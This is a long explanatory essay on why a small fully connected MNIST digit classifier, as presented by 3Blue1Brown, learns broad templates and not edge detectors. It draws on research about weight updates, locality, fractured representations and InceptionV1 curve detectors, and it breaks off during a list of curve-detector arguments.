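### Would a better minimum have had edges?

Sanderson suggests that the network "found itself a happy little local minimum" that works well without picking up more general patterns. A local minimum is a setting of the weights and biases from which every small change raises the cost. As 3Blue1Brown explains in the lesson on gradient descent, there may be many such minima, and the random starting point determines which one the network reaches, which may not be the lowest. Perhaps a luckier start would have led to a better minimum with edge detectors.

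The third paper, *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014), is about how much these valleys differ. In the theoretical part, Choromanska and colleagues simplified a fully connected ReLU network until its loss had the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet whose atoms point in irregular directions. Mathematicians had already shown that in large spin glasses the low minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest possible energy, and that the number of minima outside the band shrinks exponentially as the system grows. If large networks behave the same way, training will almost always end at a low loss.

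The theory simplifies real networks severely. It assumes that the inputs to different paths are independent random numbers, although in a real network one pixel feeds every path that starts from it. It also assumes that every path is equally likely to be active. Choromanska and colleagues call some of their assumptions "possibly unrealistic".

The experiment used 1,000 networks, trained from different random starts on MNIST images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. Each had one hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons. Larger networks had more similar test losses, while poor minima were a major problem for small ones. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 neurons to 0.41 with 500, so searching for the lowest training loss brought little benefit in large networks.

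The paper's evidence that minima are about equally good therefore applies only to large networks, and it is hard to say whether Sanderson's is one. With 16 neurons in each hidden layer, it is narrower than any network in the experiment. But because its input images are bigger, it has 13,002 parameters, which puts it between the experiment's 100-neuron networks, with about 11,000, and its 250-neuron networks, with about 28,000.

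"Equally good" also refers only to the loss. Two networks can have the same loss with very different hidden neurons, so the result doesn't show whether some equally good setting contains edge detectors. There is evidence that the exact weights matter little. When Choromanska and colleagues restricted each weight in a network to −1, 0 or 1, its accuracy on part of MNIST fell by less than 2.5 per cent.

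The theoretical half of the paper has held up less well than the experiments. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, call its assumptions about the network and the data very strong. They extended the calculation beyond ReLU and reported both strengths and weaknesses in the spin-glass approach. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), researchers have more recently stopped trying to derive an explicit link between networks and spin glasses, and instead use spin-glass models as a convenient setting for studying how gradient descent behaves with very many parameters.

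### How far a single layer gets

Removing the hidden layers is a simpler way to see what they contribute. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, connected the 784 pixels directly to ten outputs and trained this network on MNIST. It classified 92.50 per cent of the test images correctly. The network has one weight image per digit and can only add up ink, counting some pixels for the digit and others against it. By that comparison, Sanderson's two hidden layers reduce the errors from about 7.5 per cent to about 4. The gap is approximate because the two figures come from different training set-ups, but a network can evidently read most MNIST digits without hidden layers.

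Baek and colleagues wanted to know whether a different cost function would make the weights easier to read. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. It starts from a score for each digit, the weighted sum of the pixels, and turns the ten scores into probabilities. Training can always lower this cost a little more by making the correct score larger, so the weights have no natural stopping point. Their alternative, harmonic loss, starts from the distance between the input x and each digit's weight vector w, and makes the probability of a digit larger when the distance is smaller:

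pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / (1/d₁ⁿ + 1/d₂ⁿ + …), where dᵢ = ‖wᵢ − x‖

With two classes at distances 1 and 2, and n = 2, the probabilities are 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8 and 0.2. Doubling both distances doesn't change the probabilities. The cost is lowest when an image exactly matches its own digit's weight vector, so training moves each weight vector towards the centre of its class.

Training with harmonic loss instead of cross-entropy made each weight image look like a picture of its digit. It also made most weights near the border, where MNIST images are blank, almost exactly zero, whereas nothing in cross-entropy pushes those weights toward zero and they stay nonzero. The harmonic network classified 92.49 per cent of the 10,000 test images correctly, one image fewer than the cross-entropy network.

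The close scores are not very surprising, because both networks use the same kind of rule. The nearest weight vector is the one with the largest value of w·x − ½‖w‖², which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A single layer with biases can already express any such rule, so training with harmonic loss differs only in which of these rules it produces. The look of Sanderson's weight images is therefore a poor guide to how well a network works. Messy weights and clean pictures of digits can give the same accuracy, and neither of these networks detects edges.

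### Curves and templates in bilinear networks

In a network with a hidden layer, the nonlinear function applied to each neuron makes it hard to trace the weights from the pixels to the outputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using bilinear layers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. The multiplication makes the layer nonlinear without a sigmoid or ReLU, and the layer can still be analysed exactly.

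A neuron with two inputs shows how. Suppose it computes (p + q) × (p − q). Its two sets of weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), both mix p with q, and neither looks informative. But the product equals p² − q², so the neuron is really measuring p as evidence for something and q as evidence against it. Pearce and colleagues do the same with a whole layer. For each digit they combine all the neurons that feed its output and rewrite the digit's score as a sum:

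score = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is a pattern that can be drawn as an image, and each λ measures how strongly that pattern counts for or against the digit. The patterns are directions in the layer, and none need match a single neuron.

On MNIST, the strongest positive pattern for each digit either responds to a curve segment typical of that digit or resembles a typical example of the whole digit. For a 5, the two strongest patterns respond to its horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to its lower part. Patterns that count against a 5 are harder to interpret, but one responds to an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have its flat stroke. Only a few of the 512 patterns for each digit have much weight, and keeping just a handful lowers accuracy by about 0.01 per cent.

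Two checks beyond visual inspection support these results. The strongest patterns were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, in which a network had to determine whether an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The decomposition produced one dominant pattern, which computed exactly the right similarity.

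The training method affected how readable the patterns were. Without regularisation, they concentrated on a few outlying pixels, a sign of overfitting. When Pearce and colleagues added random noise to the training images, the patterns became smoother and more like digits, and fewer of them mattered. This is another reason not to assume that one network's weights look typical of all digit classifiers.

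The patterns include recognisable strokes, but they don't confirm the layered story, because they come straight from the pixels through a single nonlinear layer, with no stage of edges underneath. They are closer to Nielsen's hidden neurons for the four pieces of a 0 than to Sanderson's sequence. Bilinear layers are also a special design, and the method does not work on a network with sigmoids like the one in the video. When Pearce and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the strongest patterns did act as local edge detectors, for example for the gap between trouser legs. Whether edges appear therefore depends on the images, even within one kind of network.

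### Reading a layer of 16 neurons

Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, studied a fully connected ReLU network closer to the one in the video. It has hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons, so its last hidden layer is the same size as Sanderson's. For each hidden neuron, they took the difference between the average of the training images that activated it and the average of those that did not. The resulting picture shows where ink makes the neuron more or less likely to be active. Unlike a weight image, it can be made for a neuron in any layer.

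They also examined the weights from the 16 neurons to the ten outputs. The table lists the neurons they singled out for five of the digits.

| Digit | Neurons that count for it | Neurons that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 8 | 4, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 6, 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2, 3 |

Yerrapati and colleagues conclude that the classifier does not rely on any single neuron and that each digit depends on a combination of supporting and opposing ones. This alone doesn't count against the layered story, because the hand-set neuron for 9 also combined supporting and opposing inputs. The story fails only if the combined neurons don't correspond to parts of digits.

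The table gives some reason to doubt that they do. Neuron 6 counts for both 0 and 1, but a loop neuron ought to favour 0 and a long-line neuron ought to favour 1, so it doesn't obviously fit either role. Neurons 2 and 3 both count for a 6 and against a 9, though both digits consist of a loop and a stroke. These neurons might respond to where the loop is, but then neuron 2 should not also favour a 1, which has no loop.

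This is suggestive evidence at most. Yerrapati and colleagues read the weights from a heatmap, and a weight's effect also depends on how active its neuron is. They don't report the network's accuracy, and they didn't change any neuron's activation to see whether the answer changed. Averaging thousands of images also blurs what they have in common, so a neuron that responds to a loop in several positions could leave only a smudge.

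### The best current description

In a network like Sanderson's, each neuron in the first hidden layer compares the entire image with one broad, irregular template, adding for ink in some places and subtracting for ink in others. The later layers receive only the 16 resulting activations, which they use as evidence for and against each digit.

3Blue1Brown asks readers to draw a 3, slowly extend it into an 8, and watch which first-layer neurons change as the network's answer changes. Suppose closing the left side of the 3 adds 20 bright pixels, and one neuron has a weight of 0.5 on each. Its weighted sum rises by 10. If the sum was −5 for the 3, it is now 5, and the activation rises from about 0.01 to about 0.99. The neuron helps distinguish an 8 from a 3 without detecting an edge or a loop, because it only measures ink on the left. A 0 or a 6 also has ink there, so the network needs other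 neurons, with other templates, to separate those digits from an 8.

This description is well supported for the first hidden layer, because the weight images show nearly everything that determines what its neurons do. It is less certain for the second hidden layer, whose neurons may respond to mixtures that have no everyday name, as the table above suggests. That layer may also represent something like a stroke or a loop as a direction spread over several neurons, as in the bilinear networks.

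## Why did training not find edges?

The hand-set edge neuron shows that the digit network could represent edge detectors. Gradient descent adjusted the same 784 weights per neuron but produced broad, irregular templates. The way a single training step changes a single weight explains most of this result.

### How a weight image forms

Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from pixel j to neuron i in the first hidden layer, xⱼ the brightness of that pixel, and zᵢ the neuron's weighted sum, with its bias, before the sigmoid. The weight can affect the cost C only through this sum. If the weight rises by a tiny amount, the sum rises by that amount times xⱼ. The slope of the cost for that weight is therefore a product of two numbers:

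∂C/∂wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ = ∂C/∂zᵢ

The number δᵢ is the neuron's error signal, the rate at which the cost function for the current image rises with the neuron's sum. It depends on the label, every later layer and how steep the sigmoid is at that sum. But each neuron has only one error signal per image, so pixels differ only in brightness in this formula.

Gradient descent then subtracts the slope, multiplied by a small step size η called the learning rate. For all 784 weights together, this amounts to adding a faint copy of the training image to the weight image when δᵢ is negative, and subtracting one when it is positive. After any number of steps,

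trained weights = starting weights + c₁ × (image 1) + c₂ × (image 2) + …

where each c is the total of −ηδᵢ over all the times training used that image. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, derive a similar formula for networks whose neurons see only small patches. There, each update is a weighted sum of the patches that activate the neuron. In a fully connected network, the patch is the whole image.

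Suppose each image has only four pixels, and the fourth is always black. Training uses image A and then image B, with a learning rate of 0.5. The neuron's error signal is −0.4 for A and +0.2 for B.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Starting weights | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| After A (add 0.2 × A) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
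| After B (subtract 0.1 × B) | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Pixel 4 ends up with the largest weight although it never had any effect, because its weight is still the random number it started with. In MNIST, 67 of the 784 pixels are black in all 60,000 training images, most of them near the corners and edges of the frame. The weights from those pixels never change, so an image of the weights shows their random starting values there.

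The random starting weights can also hide what the neuron has learned elsewhere. Nielsen's first program draws each starting weight from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose training raises the weights on a region of 100 pixels by 0.2 each. A digit that fills 60 of those pixels then adds 12 more to the neuron's sum than before, enough to take the sum from −6 to 6 and the activation from 0.002 to 0.998. A shift of 0.2 would be hard to see in the weight image among random values five times as large. Sanderson's weights may look "almost random" partly for this reason, though that depends on the size of his starting weights.

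The learned part of the weight image should look blobby. Neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke tend to be bright together, so they receive similar updates, and adding many slightly different digits produces a smudge. An edge detector is still possible in principle, because 60,000 images can combine into almost any pattern on the pixels that are ever lit. But each digit covers a large part of the frame, so the coefficients would have to be chosen very precisely for the added and subtracted digits to cancel almost everywhere except in one small patch.

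Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.99, pixel 4's weight of 0.6 falls to about 0.004 after 500 steps. The contributions of images from early in training fade in the same way. Weight decay removes the noise from the blank border and leaves a weighted sum of recent training images, which is easier to read but no more likely to be an edge.

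### Scrambled digits are just as easy

Nothing in the update formula refers to the position of a pixel. A thought experiment makes the consequence exact.

1. Pick one random reordering of the 784 pixels and apply it to every training and test image. To a person, the digits now look like static.
2. Take a fully connected network with some set of starting weights. Make a twin for the scrambled images by reordering the first-layer weights in the same way and copying every other number unchanged.
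3. Give an ordinary image to the original network and the scrambled version to its twin. Each weight multiplies the same brightness as before, so the sums, activations, outputs, cost and error signals are identical.
4. Every first-layer update is an error signal times a brightness, so the twin's weights change by the same amounts in their new places. The twin is still an exact reordered copy after one step, and therefore after a million.
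5. The starting weights are independent draws from the same distribution, so the twin's reordered start is exactly as likely as the original's. Over many random starts, the two kinds of network reach any given accuracy equally often.

A fully connected network therefore has no built-in bias towards combining neighbouring pixels, unlike a convolutional one, whose small filters combine only nearby pixels. Weight decay does not change this, because it penalises every weight by the same rule.

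Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*. They scrambled the training and test images in the same way, to varying degrees, and trained several networks five times each. The fully connected networks, including one with a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, recognised objects as well in scrambled images as in ordinary ones. The convolutional networks did better than the fully connected ones on ordinary photographs but lost that advantage on fully scrambled ones.

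A fully connected network may still be able to learn edges. If the original network learned an edge detector, its twin would learn the same detector with the pixels scattered, and undoing the reordering would bring back the edge. The argument shows only that any preference for local patterns has to come from the images, through the way neighbouring pixels vary together. The evidence suggests that the digits gave the network very little reason to use local patterns.

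### How little the first layer has to do

The digit network has too few neurons to describe a digit by its edges. Each MNIST digit is scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels. Covering that box takes 16 patches of 5 by 5 pixels, the size of the hand-set edge neuron, even if the patches don't overlap. Detecting edges at four angles in each patch would take 64 neurons, and the first hidden layer has 16. Those 16 could detect edges at only one angle across the box, and would miss strokes that fell between two patches. The network's loss would probably be higher than with 16 broad templates, each of which measures something about every image.

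Larger networks have enough neurons for edges, but they can fail to learn them for a different reason. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used the name lazy training for cases where a network fits its data while its weights hardly move from their random starting values. Suppose a score is the sum of N active ReLU neurons, each multiplied by an output weight of size 1/√N. Shifting each neuron's activation by 1/√N in the helpful direction raises an image's score by 1, since N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1. If the image has 100 fully bright pixels, each first-layer weight on those pixels has to move by 1/(100√N).

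| Neurons in the layer | Shift in each activation | Shift in each weight | Shift as a share of a typical starting weight of 0.036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 7 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.3 per cent |

Fitting thousands of images requires larger weight changes than fitting one, but the trend is the same. In a very wide network, the weights change so little that the output is nearly a linear function of the changes, and training amounts to a kernel method with a similarity measure set by the random initial weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the contrast between this "lazy" learning and "rich" learning, in which the hidden layers change substantially, among the simplified limits from which theorists have learned the most.

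A model can classify MNIST digits very well without a trained first layer. The kernel method of Zhang and colleagues, which learns no features, misread 1.2 per cent of the test digits. In *Fast, Simple and Accurate Handwritten Digit Classification*, McDonnell, Tissera and colleagues (2015) gave a network one large hidden layer with random weights and trained only the weights from that layer to the outputs. Each hidden neuron took input from a patch of random size and position. The error rate was below 1 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for Sanderson's network. So even when small patches help, the weights inside them need not form edges.

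These results depend on having a great many hidden neurons, and the digit network's first layer has only 16. Random templates would reduce the 784 pixels to 16 arbitrary measurements and lose most of what separates the digits, so the layer did have to learn something. But since a network with no hidden layer already classifies about 92 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, the first layer only had to learn templates that fix some of the remaining errors, and many sets of 16 templates would do that.

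### Was it a local minimum?

Sanderson's explanation that the network found a "happy little local minimum" partly fits these results. Training stopped at weights that work, and another random start would have led to different ones. Simon and colleagues similarly compare a trained network to a physical system that settles into a local minimum.

Taken strictly, the phrase is wrong for this network, because some small changes to the weights don't affect the cost. The 67 pixels that are always black have 67 × 16 = 1,072 weights, and changing any of these has no effect on the training cost. At best, the network reached a minimum that is flat in more than a thousand directions. Sanderson doesn't report checking whether it reached such a minimum, or whether the cost would have kept falling with more training.

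The phrase also misleadingly suggests that a better minimum would have contained edges. For 16 neurons, the count of patches above makes that unlikely. In larger networks the training loss is often already close to its lowest possible value, so it can't settle the question. Zhang and colleagues' fully connected network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly but scored only about 50 per cent on new ones. Better weights certainly exist for such networks, since a fully connected network can copy a convolutional one by setting the weights outside each patch to zero and repeating the rest. But the loss doesn't favor those weights if they fit the training images equally well.

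Some evidence suggests that such settings are hard to reach. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, cites 2019 work by d'Ascoli and colleagues that rewrote convolutional networks as fully connected ones and found that gradient descent has difficulty reaching the corresponding weights. Deza and colleagues cite a proof that some problems are easy for a convolutional network to learn by gradient descent but hard for a fully connected one of reasonable size. In both cases the difficulty is in getting to a solution from a random start, and it would remain even if every minimum were equally deep.

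### What makes local detectors appear

If ordinary training does little to favour local patterns, an added penalty might. Neyshabur looked for a penalty that assumes nothing about images. He started from a convolutional network with one layer of 9 by 9 filters followed by two fully connected layers. He made a locally connected version, in which each position has its own filter, and a fully connected version with about 256 million weights. He trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Removing the shared filters lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing the small patches lowered it by another 7, so locality helped much more than sharing.

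The penalty he added to the fully connected network is a version of a statistical method called LASSO. It is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, whereas ordinary weight decay corresponds to a penalty on their squares, and the two favour different solutions. Suppose 16 neighbouring pixels are nearly always bright together, and the neuron needs a total weight of 4 on the group.

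| How the neuron spreads the weight | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on each of the 16 pixels | 1 | 4 |
| 4 on one pixel | 16 | 4 |

Weight decay strongly favours spreading the weight across pixels. The absolute penalty doesn't affect how weight is divided among exactly equivalent pixels, but if one is slightly more informative, it favours putting all the weight on that pixel and setting the others to zero. Neyshabur's method, β-LASSO, also resets to zero any weight whose size falls below β times the strength of the penalty.

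| Network | Training | Test accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 87.05 |
| Locally connected | Ordinary | 85.86 |
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 78.63 |
| Fully connected | Absolute penalty only (β = 0) | 82.45 |
| Fully connected | β-LASSO, β = 1 | 82.52 |
| Fully connected | β-LASSO, β = 50 | 85.19 |

With the strongest threshold, the fully connected network came within 0.7 points of the locally connected one. After ordinary training, its first-layer weights were dense, with similar values at neighbouring pixels, much as the sum-of-images formula predicts. After β-LASSO, most were zero, and the rest lay in small regions of the image. Within each region, a neuron used only scattered pixels, which fits the example above, since a bright pixel's immediate neighbours add little new information.

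By the scrambling argument, β-LASSO would have reached the same accuracy on scrambled photographs, so the locality came from the images. However, Neyshabur also trained on copies of the photographs altered by an automatic method that includes shifts and rotations. These alterations depend on which pixels are neighbours, so they may have supplied some of the information about layout.

Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, found that such a penalty doesn't always close the gap. One of their tasks was to recognise spoken digits from signals sorted by sound frequency. Networks whose neurons each took input from a narrow band of neighbouring frequencies did better than networks whose neurons received all frequencies. Penalising absolute weight size made the unrestricted neurons concentrate on particular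 bands and improved their networks' accuracy, but not to the level of the networks with built-in bands. When the researchers scrambled the frequencies before assigning the bands, the bands no longer gave an advantage.

Local detectors can also appear without a penalty if the images have the right statistics. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, made artificial 28 by 28 images by smoothing random noise and then pushing the values towards two extremes, which produced patches with sharp borders. They trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons to distinguish finely patterned images from coarse ones, and it reached more than 98 per cent accuracy. About half of the neurons ended up with sizeable weights only in one small region of the image. The weights of the others formed wave-like patterns across the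 whole image.

To measure how local a neuron is, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = (w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + …) / (w₁² + w₂² + …)²

The ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and 1/784, or about 0.001, if all 784 weights are equal. Random weights from a bell curve give about 3/784, or 0.004. For the hand-set edge neuron, with five weights of 4 and ten of −2, the ratio is 1,440/120² = 0.1. In their network, the ratio rose during training for the local neurons and stayed very small for the wave-like ones.

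Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on control images drawn from a Gaussian distribution. These images kept the average relationship between every pair of pixels in the originals but lost the sharp borders, so they looked blurry. The network was nearly as accurate, yet none of its neurons became local. Pairwise relationships were therefore not enough to produce local neurons. A sharp border involves many pixels at once, and the network can detect it only through higher-order statistics, which describe relationships among three or more pixels. Ingrosso and Goldt found that the network trained on the original images at first learned just as it did from the control images. Its weights became local only later, when higher-order statistics began to affect training.

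Handwritten digits also have sharp borders, yet Sanderson's network did not develop local neurons. No experiment settles why, but his setup differs from Ingrosso and Goldt's in at least three relevant ways. In their images, any pattern is equally likely to occur anywhere, whereas MNIST digits sit in the centre of the frame. A small window can measure the texture of their images, while telling a 4 from a 9 may require comparing distant parts of the image. They also used far more data. One experiment, on 20 by 20 images, used 40 million examples, over 600 times as many as MNIST.

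A local neuron is also not necessarily an edge detector. The clearest reports of edge and stroke detectors in fully connected networks trained on digits come from networks that reconstruct their input instead of classifying it. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, trained two autoencoders on MNIST, each with 256 hidden neurons. In one, they switched off a random half of the hidden neurons at each training step. Its neurons appeared to detect edges, strokes and spots in different places. The ordinary autoencoder's neurons had no obvious meaning on their own, although it reconstructed the images about equally well. A neuron can't rely on others to cancel its mistakes when they may be switched off at any step, so it has to be useful by itself. Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006) also obtained stroke detectors from handwritten numerals, using a method that allows only a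 few active neurons per image.

Reconstruction is more likely than classification to make a network find strokes, because the network has to account for every bright pixel, while a classifier can ignore anything that does not affect the label. Both autoencoder studies also imposed a constraint on the hidden neurons. The digit network had neither the reconstruction task nor the constraint.

Liang and colleagues' theory offers a partial explanation of why small patches help with new images. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is less than 2/η, so training can't settle in a valley more sharply curved than that. They proved that, for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, this limit on curvature guarantees that a network with small patches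 performs similarly on new data and training data. Earlier proofs had shown that the same limit gives no such guarantee for fully connected networks on such data.

The guarantee is loose because its bound on the gap in performance between training data and new data shrinks at best as the sixth root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes at least 64 times as much data. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer and idealized inputs. Liang and colleagues also constructed data on which small patches don't prevent a network from memorising, but they found that patches from CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to isolate in the way that makes this memorising possible. The theory concerns accuracy on new data and doesn't predict that the patches will contain edges.

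### The fractured representation hypothesis

A broader claim is that the usual way of training networks causes the problem, whatever the images. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that a network that performs well must have organised its knowledge well. It hypothesises that ordinary gradient descent tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured when the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled when things that should be independent affect one another.

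Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning that pixel's colour. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel also gives a picture. Visitors had bred one network that draws a skull. Kumar's team converted it to a standard layered form, kept the layout, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the new network by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

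The two skulls look the same, but the networks' hidden neurons differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's hidden neurons show irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas such changes in the trained network distorted the picture without any recognisable meaning. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to show but published the full set.

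This is close to the layered story, with one neuron for each recognisable part. Gradient descent did not find it, even though suitable weights existed for the same layout. One objection is that the trained network may contain the parts as directions over several neurons. Kumar and colleagues tested this by recombining the neurons with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. These results weaken the objection but don't rule it out, because neurons can be recombined in infinitely many ways and the tests covered only some.

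The case for extending the skull result to large networks is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong in all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They argue that a larger model could still be fractured internally, which is possible, but then improved behaviour can't count as evidence against the hypothesis. They don't blame gradient descent alone. An earlier study that bred networks towards a fixed target picture also produced bloated ones, which suggests that aiming directly at a target may be part of the cause.

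Later work supports the observation but disputes how general the cause is. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same pictures and found that the wiring and the number of layers mattered a great deal. When they kept the bred network's sparse connections and reset the remaining weights, gradient descent recovered some of the symmetry. Removing neurons that duplicated others in the same layer also helped, in one case reducing 5,477 weights to 343. They scored each network by the share of its weights that could change slightly while an image-recognising model still identified the picture. Three standard methods of removing weights scored 0 on all three pictures, while the weakest version of their method scored between 0.05 and 0.07 and better optimisation raised the score.

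Do and colleagues describe ordinary training as trapped in local minima, as Sanderson does. Their evidence is that settings with lower training loss also had higher scores. But their score measures reusable parts only indirectly, since a weight that hardly affects the picture passes as easily as one that opens a mouth. The trapped networks each drew a single picture, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a digit classifier.

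Changing the cost function can have a similar effect without changing the wiring. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to reconstruct the hidden activations of the first, and rewarded the first for having activations that are easy to reconstruct. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular hidden neurons. On modular division, a network with the extra term learned to answer unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps as one with weight decay alone, comparing medians over eight runs. This count excludes the work of training the second network. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that an open-ended search like Picbreeder's might be necessary, and this result makes that less likely.

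The dispute is about differences between networks that the cost does not measure. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) illustrates this with the function y = |x|. One network can compute it as k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) with k = 1, so that one weight sets the slope on both sides. Another can use a separate weight for each side, a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x), with a and b both equal to 1. Their outputs are identical, so any cost based only on outputs is the same for both. But raising k to 2 makes both sides steeper, while raising a to 2 makes only the right side steeper.

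Lehman and Stanley tested whether the difference matters by repeatedly retraining networks on part of their inputs and testing them on the rest. Networks with a shared representation forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch, as long as the new task was compatible with the shared structure and the change was not too large. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point in causal terms, arguing that two representations can agree on all observed data but respond differently to an intervention.

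Sanderson's network could be fractured in this sense, for example by using unrelated templates to recognise the upper loops of 8s and 9s. Its accuracy of 96 per cent is equally compatible with separate templates and a shared loop detector, and none of these studies examined a digit classifier. A direct test would be to retrain the network on 9s with a new style of loop and check whether it also got better at recognising 8s with that loop.

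## Do any trained networks detect edges and then parts?

Some convolutional networks trained on photographs come much closer to the layered story than the digit network does. Researchers traced parts of one of them, InceptionV1, weight by weight and found neurons that detect lines, curves, circles, dog heads and cars, which the network builds from simpler neurons in earlier layers. InceptionV1 also contains much that the story leaves out, and its answers depend less on shape than those neurons would suggest.

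### Small patches and shared weights

The hand-set edge neuron could detect a bar in only one place, and a fully connected layer needs another 785 numbers for each further place. A convolutional layer slides one 5 by 5 patch of weights, with a single bias, across the image and records an activation at every position, which gives a map of where the bars are. On a 28 by 28 image the patch fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so the layer uses 26 numbers where 576 fully connected neurons would use 452,160.

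A layer has many such filters, and each produces its own map, called a channel. Studies of these networks usually call a whole channel a "neuron" or "unit", because every position in it uses the same weights. A filter in the next layer also covers a small patch, but it has a separate grid of weights for each channel below. A 5 by 5 filter above a layer of 200 channels has 5 × 5 × 200 = 5,000 weights. Each of its 200 grids can be viewed as a small picture showing where activity in one lower channel raises or lowers the neuron's activation. Anyone who knows what the lower channel responds to can interpret that picture.

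Stacking layers increases the area of the image that each later neuron covers. Two 5 by 5 filters in succession cover 9 by 9 pixels, and a third extends this to 13 by 13. As in LeNet-5, the design ensures that later neurons cover larger areas, but training determines whether early neurons detect edges and whether later ones combine them into parts.

### Ten neurons for curves

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters and classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2020 and 2021, a group based mainly at OpenAI published Circuits, a series of articles about the network that began with *Zoom In*. They sorted the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families by what the neurons respond to, and warned that some families were grouped only for convenience.

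The first layer consists mostly of striped edge filters and colour-contrast detectors. Many second-layer neurons respond to an edge at a given angle regardless of which side is darker, and even if the edge shifts slightly, like Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells. About a quarter of the neurons in the third layer respond to lines, and a few others respond to tiny curves or corners.

The group studied ten curve detectors in the fifth layer most closely. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

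1. **Feature visualisation.** A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise one neuron's activation. For these neurons the result is always a curve, and since the program made every change to raise the activation, the curve must be a cause of it.
2. **Photographs.** The ImageNet images that activate a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Moderate activations go with flatter or slightly misaligned curves.
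3. **Drawn curves.** The neurons respond to artificial curves near their preferred orientation and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
4. **Rotation.** When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, its activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation took over.
5. **Construction.** The weights into the neurons amount to a readable method of detecting curves.
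6. **Use.** The neurons feed later ones that involve curves, such as detectors of circles and spirals.
7. **Replacement.** The researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, using only their understanding of the method, and its neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

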